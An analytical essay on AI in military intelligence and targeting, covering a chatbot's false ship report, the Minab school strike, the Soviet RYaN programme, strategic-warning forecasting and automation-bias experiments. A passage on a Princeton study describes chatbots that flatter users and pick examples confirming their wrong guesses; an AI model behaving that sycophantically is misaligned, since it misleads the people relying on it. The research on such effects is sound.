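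A misleading format also contributed to the false alarm of June 1980, when NORAD's test message looked like a real warning. SAC's officers could check that message against direct data from satellites and radars, but the recipients of the ship report had no such data on their screens and had to find the analyst or the original sources to verify the report.

They may also have known little about the report's author. According to the senators' letter, the report came from a command responsible for the Pacific, but the ship was in the Middle East. Colleagues in the same office can learn which analysts rely heavily on chatbots, but a distant headquarters receives only the finished report.

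The Pentagon's principles ought to cover such a case. According to Schuler, they require military AI to be traceable and reliable, and they make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgement. But CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The analyst may have failed to question the answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or equally because nobody had explained what checking meant. An analyst can read a chatbot's answer carefully, find it clear and plausible, and sincerely report that a human has reviewed it, without opening any of the sources.

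### Counting unsupported statements

CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. Their claim suggests that the ship report was not an isolated error, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Ten false reports among a hundred written with chatbots would be much more alarming than ten among a million.

Evaluators can directly measure how often a model makes unsupported statements. They give the model some documents and a question, split its answer into separate statements, and count the statements that nothing in the documents supports. When the model cites documents, the evaluators also check whether each one contains what the model attributes to it.

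These two measurements can give quite different results. A model may make a true statement that one document supports but cite a different document, or it may cite a real document for a statement that no document supports. A citation to a nonexistent document is the easiest kind to catch, because a search for the document fails. When the document exists but doesn't support the statement, somebody has to read it to find the error, so a report full of citations can look well sourced when it isn't.

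The choice of questions also affects the result. If the documents always contain the answer, the test measures how well a model finds and repeats information. In the ship case, the documents may not have shown what the cargo was for, and the correct answer would then have been that nobody could tell. A useful test for intelligence work would include many questions that the documents don't answer and count how often the model responds that it can't answer them.

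Small error rates add up in a long report. Suppose that the sources support 99% of a model's statements and that its errors are independent. The chance that a report with 20 statements contains at least one unsupported statement is then

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If the model's accuracy improves to 99.9%, the chance that a report contains an error falls to about 2%. In practice, errors are likely to cluster, since a model that misreads the cargo once may repeat the mistake throughout the report. Fewer reports would then contain errors, but each of those would have several that seem to support one another.

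An average is also a poor guide to the claims that matter most, because rare findings are as prone to false alarms here as in missile warning. Suppose five ships in 100,000 are carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot reading the ships' manifests recognises all five but is wrong about one in every 1,000 of the others. About 95% of its reports of nuclear parts will then be false, even though it is correct on about 99.9% of the manifests. To know how far to trust a chatbot's alarming findings, an agency has to test them separately from its ordinary summaries.

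Testers would also have to repeat such a test for each tool and each new version. Commands use different chatbots, so one office couldn't learn much about its own chatbot from a good result in another office.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The senators' letter also concerned a much deadlier case, in which an old record was reportedly at fault. In late February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. US investigators concluded that American forces were probably responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on how the school became a target.

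The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but no one updated the database.

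The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. Its age may not be the whole explanation, because the analyst noticed the changes that same year, and a reviewer who knew what to look for might have seen them in the imagery too. If the reviewers instead compared the site with its database entry and found "naval facility" in both places, they were checking the record against itself, and repeating the check would have added nothing.

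The Decoder reports that an estimated 120 children died, while a newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted online puts the death toll at nearly 200 people. The figures could be compatible, because the larger one may include teachers, parents and other adults, but neither account explains how its figure was reached.

### MIDB, MARS and target vetting

The main American target records are in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on staff entering information by hand. A site's entry can therefore stay the same for years after the site has changed, and users can't tell how old the information is unless the software displays when someone last confirmed it. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. Target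 data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old in Syria in the mid-2010s, long before the war with Iran.

The Defense Intelligence Agency plans to replace MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the change is years behind schedule. In 2020, GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in MIDB. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, an agency spokesperson didn't address them directly and referred to its analysts' thorough work.

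A new database could have helped save the school only if the tool containing the 2019 note fed into it and the software showed the conflict between the note and the old classification to someone with the authority to resolve it. If the database stored both without flagging the conflict, a planner could still have seen "naval facility" with the contradictory note several clicks away.

American doctrine gives commanders another chance to catch such errors. They decide whether to strike a target and must distinguish military sites from civilian ones. They can also request target vetting, in which specialists check whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command, which ran the war, reviewed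 its targets before the operations began, but it remains unclear whether it asked for vetting.

Vetting also might not have caught the mistake. Specialists who relied on the target database and the seven-year-old pictures could easily have made the same mistake. They would have found the analyst's note if they had searched the unlinked tool, and recent satellite images might have revealed a school. Vetting adds more when the people doing it use different sources from the people who chose the target.

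### What part AI and speed played

AI was certainly used during the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software platform. The Decoder reports that the two systems together suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports do not establish that Claude or Maven suggested the school as a target.

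The public explanations differ on who or what was responsible. The senators cite reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data, so in their account the platform was part of the failure. In the Los Angeles Times account, the central failures are the missed note and the unconnected systems, and both could have occurred without any AI. The newsletter that Sommer reposted alleges that commanders bypassed warnings that the databases were out of date, whereas The Decoder reports that the 2019 note never reached them. These accounts could both be true if commanders knew in general that their records were old but had no warning about this building.

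Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven and later its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, mainly blames the command. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. His view carries some weight because he helped bring AI into the armed forces, but that role may also incline him to look for causes other than AI.

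The school would quite possibly have been on the target list without AI, since human planners working from the same database would also have seen a naval facility. But planners without AI might have proposed fewer targets. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war and warned that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded. Even if the software processes every record correctly, a longer list is more dangerous because it will include more records that were already wrong. If one record in 500 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, a list of 50 targets will include such a building in about one campaign in ten, while a list of 1,000 will include two on average.

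Generating targets faster does more damage if the number of reviewers stays the same, because twenty times as many targets leave a twentieth of the time to review each one. An armed force could hire more reviewers or strike more slowly, but it would lose part of the advantage that made AI attractive. The number of people who reviewed the list and the time they spent on the Minab site are not public, so the argument about speed is plausible but unproven in this case.

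AI might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for human review. If a public map labelled the building as a school, even a simple program could have detected the conflict. Public maps contain errors too, so a mismatch should trigger a new check of the site rather than an automatic change to the record. Such software would produce false alerts, but an unnecessary check usually wastes only time.

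### Wrong answers and wrong records

The AI reportedly made the error in the ship case, whereas the error in Minab was reportedly in the information that AI or human planners would have used. So a safeguard that prevents one kind of error may not prevent the other.

| Possible safeguard | Chinese ship | School in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| A more reliable model | Might have avoided the false identification | Little help if it relied on the same record |
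| Comparing the finding with its sources | Would probably have exposed the error | Would have confirmed the error, because the database listed a naval facility |
| Linking more databases | Would have given the chatbot more to combine, rightly or wrongly | Might have brought up the 2019 note |
| A new satellite image | Little help, because the cargo was inside the ship | Might have revealed the school |

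Somebody must therefore check both whether an AI's statement matches its sources and whether those sources are accurate. Measurements of hallucination cover only the first check, so a model that correctly copied "naval facility" from the database would get a perfect score even if the record was out of date.

Provenance helps with both kinds of error if it includes dates. An officer can question the word "nuclear" if it has no source, and can ask for a new picture of a target that no one has confirmed since 2019. A provenance record for targets, like the one DIU wants for missile-threat software, would need to include the date when a person last verified the site, not just the date when someone last opened or copied the entry. Otherwise, the several reviews in Minab that changed nothing could have made an old classification look recently checked.

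A mistake in an AI-written report can also become a wrong record that another model relies on. Suppose a false report about a ship enters an intelligence database before anyone discovers the mistake. A month later, another analyst asks a chatbot about the shipping company involved, and the chatbot finds the report and cites it correctly. Because the answer has a real source, a check for unsupported statements will pass it. A third analyst who finds both the report and the answer may mistake them for independent pieces of evidence.

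To prevent this, the agency that discovers a false report has to withdraw every copy and trace everything that people or software have written using it. That is feasible if each document lists its sources, but very hard if a chatbot has blended them into new text. This will matter more as target databases become more automated, because software that updates records quickly could have replaced "naval facility" with "school" in 2019, but could enter a chatbot's mistake just as quickly.

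## Predicting an attack from many weak signs

A strategic warning comes days to months before an attack. It seldom depends on a single report, unlike the plan to board the Chinese ship. Leaders can keep a decision to attack secret, but the preparations are harder to hide. Troops move towards a border, hospitals build up their blood supplies and ministers cancel trips. Each of these signs usually has a harmless cause, so analysts have to judge them together.

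### How analysts add up the signs

Analysts usually start with a list of indicators, events they would expect to see before an attack. They give each indicator a weight, watch for it, and use what they see to estimate how likely an attack is. The weight should depend on how much more often the indicator appears before an attack than at other times. Loading nuclear weapons onto extra aircraft deserves more weight than a blood drive, because crews rarely do it and hospitals hold blood drives all the time.

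In an invented example, one month in a thousand precedes an attack. Analysts watch for troops near the border, cancelled leave and blood sent to field hospitals. Each sign appears in 90% of the months before an attack and in 5% of other months, so each one multiplies the odds by 18. If the signs are independent, all three together move the odds from 999 to 1 against an attack to nearly 6 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 85%. But a large military exercise can produce all three at once. If the signs always appear together, the second and third add no information, and the probability is about 2%.

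A computer model does the same sum with far more signs, using weights that people choose or that it learns from past wars and peaceful periods. It can take in satellite images, news reports and phone data from many countries at once, and may find a pattern that analysts missed. But it can mistake military exercises for preparations for war, unless its training data include plenty of exercises that ended peacefully.

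### What the KGB looked for

The Soviet Union tried to computerise this work in RYaN, a programme that was under way when Petrov's satellites raised their false alarm in 1983. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, announced the programme to senior officers in May 1981 and became Soviet leader the following year. A study published by the CIA (1997) concluded that the fears behind RYaN were probably genuine, although some observers later dismissed the programme as propaganda.

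The main public source on RYaN's early years is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review that the government partly declassified in 2015. It explains why Moscow wanted earlier warning than radar could give. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to base in West Germany would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. In a directive of February 1983, the KGB assumed that 7 to 10 days would pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the attack. An agent who detected the decision could therefore give Soviet leaders a week to respond.

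The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists signs its officers were to look for in politics, the armed forces, intelligence, civil defence and the economy. Some would have been alarming, such as crews fitting nuclear weapons to bombers outside the alert force. Others happen all the time, such as many official cars parked at the White House, politicians returning early from holiday, officials leaving a dinner together, museums closing for repairs, and campaigns for blood donors outside the big cities. The list also includes the mass slaughter of livestock. In Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of essays on East German files, the retired CIA officer Benjamin Fischer argues that such entries reflected how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war.

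By 1986 the catalogue contained 292 indicators, and the Stasi, East Germany's security service, reported that it could cover 226 of them. If each of those 226 appeared for harmless reasons in one month out of 20, officers would see about 11 in an ordinary month. Fischer found no evidence that either service had ranked the indicators, weighted them or decided how many would amount to a warning. A watch officer who saw 15 signs in a month would not have known whether that was normal or a cause for alarm.

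### A score for the balance of power

The Advisory Board also describes a computer model with a database of 40,000 weighted elements, which the KGB reportedly put into use in 1979. About 200 employees fed it data, including secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce and currency reserves. The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its designers thought 60 was safe and 70 desirable. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

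This model measured strength. Its warning about American intentions came from KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it became far stronger, so no data in the model could show that it did not want to. Because the American score was fixed, a decline in the Soviet economy would also bring the danger line closer, even if the United States did nothing. Most of the leaders who received the monthly results had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a single scientific-looking number appealed to them.

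It is unclear how much the number influenced them. The board found no evidence that the model was linked to military plans or that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, prepared any response to a low score. Fischer's finding that the KGB had not weighted its signs seems to contradict the board's account of 40,000 weighted elements. The two may describe different things, since the model compared national strength while the catalogue listed events for officers to watch. The East German files mention software problems that were apparently never solved, so the model may not have worked as well in practice as the board's sources claimed.

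### How orders to find signs produced them

The directive of February 1983 required the KGB's London office to report on preparations for an attack every two weeks, even if it had learned nothing new. This was sound in principle because headquarters needs to know when officers look for a sign and don't find it. But Moscow praised alarming reports. None of the London officers who worked on RYaN believed that an attack was near, and two of them complained that Moscow was mistaken. The officers still sent in whatever they could find, though they sometimes missed the deadline.

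In March 1984 the KGB's London office read in a British newspaper about an exercise with cruise missiles at the Greenham Common air base. It reported this to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. The office also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of warning signs, and headquarters singled it out as especially interesting. KGB field reports usually did not name their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell a newspaper story from the work of a well-placed spy. The Advisory Board concluded that the Soviet leaders' anxiety produced more reports, which then made them more anxious.

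The catalogue also listed signs that Soviet spying itself could cause, including closer surveillance of Soviet citizens, expulsions of Soviet staff and tighter security at military bases. Western security services would probably do all of these things if they noticed more Soviet spying, and from 1982 the FBI did notice Soviet agents seeking more American military plans. RYaN could therefore produce some of the signs it was meant to detect, even if Western war plans had not changed.

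Some of the material may even have come from American agencies. The agencies ran double agents, who pretended to spy for the Soviet bloc, and gave them documents to hand over. The FBI observed that some of those documents could be taken to imply that the United States was able and willing to strike first.

A language model asked to search 10,000 documents for evidence of war preparations would probably find some, so an agency should also ask it for evidence against an attack and for any expected signs that are missing.

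### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its yearly exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new procedures and simulated each step from normal readiness to a general alert, and some American aircrews practised with dummy warheads. It closely resembled the attack preparations RYaN was meant to detect. The KGB's 1984 catalogue was little help in such cases. Some entries excluded activity connected with large exercises, but another listed troops held ready "under the pretext" of an exercise. An officer could use that entry to count any exercise as a sign of attack.

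According to the Advisory Board, Soviet forces responded to the exercise by putting air units in East Germany and Poland on alert, moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and flying more than 36 intelligence missions. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets but found it hard to say how much. American intelligence detected none of the large-scale mobilisation that it expected to see before a war.

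In the popular version of the story, RYaN convinced Soviet leaders that the exercise was cover for an attack. The dates make that unlikely.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | The KGB begins using computers to assess the balance of power |
| May 1981 | Andropov announces RYaN within the KGB |
| February 1983 | The London office receives its standing order to look for signs |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds Able Archer |
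| July 1984 | The KGB creates a division to collect and assess the signs |
| February 1985 | The Stasi orders all its departments to take part |

On the day Able Archer began, an East German general circulated a record of talks in which the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that no central decisions had yet been made about RYaN. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, uses such files to argue that RYaN began as a test of computers in intelligence analysis, did not start operating until 1984 and could not have reported an attack in 1983. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, agrees that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" and adds that Soviet-bloc observers watched the exercise calmly. The blood-donor report and the Greenham Common cable are often included in accounts of the scare, but they also date from the months after the exercise.

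Other historians still consider the danger real. The National Security Archive (2018) maintains that there was a war scare and cites a secret talk in March 1981, in which Andropov told KGB officers that the international situation had seldom been so acute. But two months later, according to the East German files, he privately told the Stasi's chief that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

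Colom Piella also concludes that there was no nuclear crisis, but this doesn't follow from the evidence about RYaN. He accepts that Soviet forces made unusual moves that nobody has explained satisfactorily, and commanders could have ordered an alert without a working computer system. Most likely, some Soviet commanders took precautions against a surprise attack, while RYaN consisted of scattered reports that no one in Moscow was yet equipped to assess. Soviet archives that might settle the question remain closed.

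### What American analysts missed

American analysts made the opposite mistake. In two estimates in 1984, they stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that talk of war was propaganda. The Advisory Board thought the evidence had never justified such certainty. When analysts had no information about a Soviet unit, for instance, they apparently assumed that it had not raised its readiness. They did not learn the extent of the November alert until two weeks after the exercise ended.

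They also lacked information about their own side. Many officials told the board they could not match secret American military activity with the Soviet moves that might have been a response to it. An analyst who sees Soviet aircraft go on alert, but doesn't know that American forces have just done something provocative, may mistake a reaction for preparation for an attack or dismiss it as posturing. An AI system that receives data only on the adversary would lack the same information. To supply it, an armed force would have to give the system data on its own exercises, patrols and intelligence operations, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

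The board recommended that analysts write out each plausible explanation and rate both how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have called propaganda the most likely explanation. But if Soviet leaders did fear an attack and Washington ignored this, a provocative exercise could have led to war. This method would also suit an AI system, because a single probability of attack doesn't show how dangerous it would be to reject an explanation wrongly.

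### What current systems can predict

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) wrote the best recent survey of the field, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed research and interviewed officials, academics and companies. In April 2025 they found no AI system that could reliably predict where a crisis would break out. They sorted existing models by what each is designed to predict.

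Some models score each country's political instability up to two years ahead. Others forecast the result of an expected event, such as an election, weeks or months ahead. The most specific models predict where events such as troop movements will take place, usually a week or less in advance, which leaves the least time to act. The earliest forecasts often repeat what policymakers already know. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

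Two apparent successes are the US military's Raven Sentry, which predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and a system from the company Rhombus Power, which reportedly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Insurgent attacks are easier to predict because they happen often, and each one gives the model another example. An invasion is a single event, and one correct prediction is little evidence of a system's accuracy unless the company also publishes its other predictions. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without invading, so a system that gave the same warning then would have been right once in two attempts. The timing of the company's prediction also matters, because by early 2022 the US government was publicly warning of an invasion.

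Accuracy scores can mislead in another way, because most wars that will be going on next year have already started. Suppose that 30 of 200 countries are at war, and that over the next year three of them return to peace and three others go to war. A rule that predicts no change would be right about 194 countries, or 97%, and would identify 27 of the 30 countries then at war, but it would miss every new war. For strategic warning, developers should therefore report separately how well a model does in countries at peace, including how many false warnings it gives there. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that developers measure performance inconsistently, which makes systems hard to compare. Some of the experts they interviewed thought that people with local knowledge could still spot the risk of a new conflict more efficiently than AI.

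Language models need particularly careful testing. A model asked in 2026 whether Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 may have learned the answer in training, even if it is told to use only earlier information. A fair test uses events that have not happened yet, so testing predictions of rare events such as invasions could take many years. Balakrishnan and colleagues see more immediate promise in using language models to suggest what might happen after a sudden shock, or explanations that analysts have not considered. They also think such models are less prone to human biases. That may be true of biases caused by fatigue or pride, but a model trained on people's writing can learn their assumptions about an adversary.

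### Too few wars to learn from

Better models don't remove the shortage of examples. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but an invasion is not just a larger border incident. Balakrishnan and colleagues would like data on tens of thousands of conflicts and periods of instability, but most collections hold no more than a few hundred samples.

With so few cases, a model can easily find meaningless patterns. Suppose developers have records of ten crises, five of which led to war, and 40,000 possible signs, the number of elements in the KGB's model. If each sign were present or absent at random, about 39 of them would match the outcome of all ten crises by luck. A model that relied on those signs would fit every past case but would not help predict the next one. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of signs and testing the model on crises it has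 not seen, but each crisis they set aside for testing leaves one fewer for training.

Some of the information needed to predict an attack may not be in the data. A leader may decide on impulse or change course at the last moment. Balakrishnan and colleagues also give the example of a Tunisian fruit seller whom no government had reason to watch, but who triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire. They expect AI to be better at identifying a volatile situation than at predicting when it will erupt.

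### When people stop believing warnings

Repeated false warnings can cause a true one to fail. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* introduces RYaN with Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, and something similar happened inside the KGB. In January 1985, the acting head of the London office tried to discuss the programme with a senior colleague in Moscow, who replied with "a strong Russian expletive". If a London officer had found real evidence of an attack that month, Moscow would have received it among years of reports about newspaper stories and blood drives.

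Israel suffered from this kind of mistake in 1973. It partly mobilised that spring because of signs that Egypt might attack, but no attack came. In October, Egypt massed its forces under cover of an exercise, and Israeli intelligence judged war unlikely until almost the last moment.

A warning may have been correct even if no attack follows. If a government responds by reinforcing the border, the adversary may give up the plan, and the training data will then list the warning as a false alarm. A model trained on that data would learn to give the same signs less weight. To avoid this, the people who label the data have to record what the government did after each warning, and accept that in some cases nobody will ever know whether an attack was coming.

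## How well people catch the machine's errors

Armed forces usually rely on a person to review the machine's output. To catch an error, the reviewer needs enough time, evidence that the machine did not supply, the skill to judge that evidence, and the authority to stop the process. Stanislav Petrov had some of each in 1983. The analyst who wrote the false report on the Chinese ship apparently relied on the chatbot's answer.

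Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong output, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, can lead people to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

### Time to check

People often accept a wrong answer even when nobody is hurrying them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others.

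In the first of three experiments, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender".

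The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because some of these people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy, about 14 extra wrong answers per 100 puzzles, is a better measure. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77% on average, against 65% without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. "Regular users" in the table are people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

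| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Regular users' correct answers, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Regular users' correct answers, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Wrong advice followed after consulting the chatbot | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made everyone less accurate, partly because the researchers counted unanswered puzzles as wrong. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about equally often with and without the limit. Giving reviewers more time therefore may not help much unless they use it to check the answer.

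### Evidence the machine did not choose

Asking the same chatbot for more evidence can be worse than not checking at all, because it may supply whatever fits the user's existing belief. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this at Princeton with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. They told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence in it, received another example, and repeated the process. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

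| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Give random examples, whatever the participant guessed | 29.5% |
| Give examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Give examples that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did no better at finding the rule than people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. More people dropped out of the group that received random examples, which may have inflated that group's success rate. But even if every dropout had failed to find the rule, the rate would still have been about 25%.

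Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes's theorem. Revising a belief that way leads towards the truth if the examples come from the world, but an agreeable chatbot picks examples that fit the user's guess. A user who reasons correctly from those examples therefore becomes more certain of a wrong guess. For example, someone who guesses "numbers that increase by two" receives 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Because the guess is narrower, the example is more likely under the guess than under the real rule. If it is ten times as likely, the odds in favour of the guess rise tenfold, and two such examples raise them a hundredfold.

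An analyst who suspects that a cargo is nuclear and asks a chatbot for supporting details could make the same mistake. Asking for evidence against the idea may help, but in this experiment contradictory examples did only about half as well as random ones, and their advantage over confirming examples could have been due to chance. The analyst might learn more from a random sample of the ship's papers than from anything the chatbot selects.

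Seeing a scene directly seems to offer some protection against the machine's errors. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, Australian Army Research Centre, 2024) describes an experiment in which people viewed simulated battlefield scenes and said whether they would shoot. Some saw labels from an AI that identified objects on the screen. In simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. Staff in a warning center can't see a distant missile themselves and know about it only through instruments and other people.

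### From the general public to trained soldiers

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to distinguish their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

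People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance that a participant would switch answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. These figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on the AI rather than mistakes.

The participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart may sensibly defer to any adviser who seems competent. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute for the military because there was no reason to expect trained staff to do this task differently.

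Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's next study, *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), suggests otherwise. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by looking, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. The rates were about 8% and 18% when counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups.

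Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful, because the number of rounds they analysed is about what we would expect if they included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The 45% would then include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easier rounds and accepted every correction, they would still count as "rejecting" correct advice nearly 40% of the time. On the same assumptions, the public, who identified 52% correctly in practice, would count as rejecting it only 26% of the time. On this reading, the cadets were better than the public at both accepting good advice and resisting bad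 advice.

It isn't clear why the cadets made fewer mistakes than the public. They knew more about AI, but neither that knowledge nor their practice scores predicted mistakes once the researchers accounted for which group a person belonged to. The public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, so timing may explain some of the difference. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a little course credit and faced no real threat. The experiment supports some optimism about trained staff, but it doesn't show how an experienced officer would perform on a real night shift. It also tested only one of the two forms of automation bias, since participants had no chance to notice an aircraft that the AI had missed.

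### The USS Vincennes, 1988

Trained people with correct data can still misread it. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the crew had misinterpreted data from Aegis, the ship's computerised defence system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The crew believed that the aircraft was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, but it was climbing, fairly slowly, in a civilian air corridor.

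The first official account repeated the mistake. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares this with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft was inside its corridor, was not diving, and was flying at between 400 and 475 miles an hour.

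A change of track number probably contributed to the captain's mistake. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's captain, William Rogers, asked what track number 4474 was doing and was told it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was true, but the computer had moved the airliner to another number and given 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. Rogers was misled even though the question, the answer and the radar data were all reasonable.

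In the Iran Airbus case, the Aegis crew had measurements that pointed to an airliner, but they had to draw that conclusion themselves. A crewman wrongly reported an identification signal used by military aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe said that even without this report the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile". Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output.

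The captain of another American ship nearby, USS Sides, noticed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and emitted none of the signals of an F-14 fighter, and judged it to be an airliner. He assumed that the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture, so he did not share this judgement with them.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system misclassified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile, and later a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. American crews shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. These were two of only 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, and the other nine were against missiles.

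The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated and published a summary of its classified report. According to MIT Technology Review, the board found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. SpaceNews reports that the board wanted operators to have a larger role in choosing targets, and that it also blamed poor identification equipment and the inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The crews therefore had little outside evidence to help them question a classification.

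Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing added that air-defence controllers needed a way to talk directly to aircraft.

Patriot crews had reason to doubt their computers. A television reporter who was with a Patriot battery described false targets appearing on the screens, in an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database. But operators who know that a system sometimes displays false targets can't tell from that alone which targets are false.

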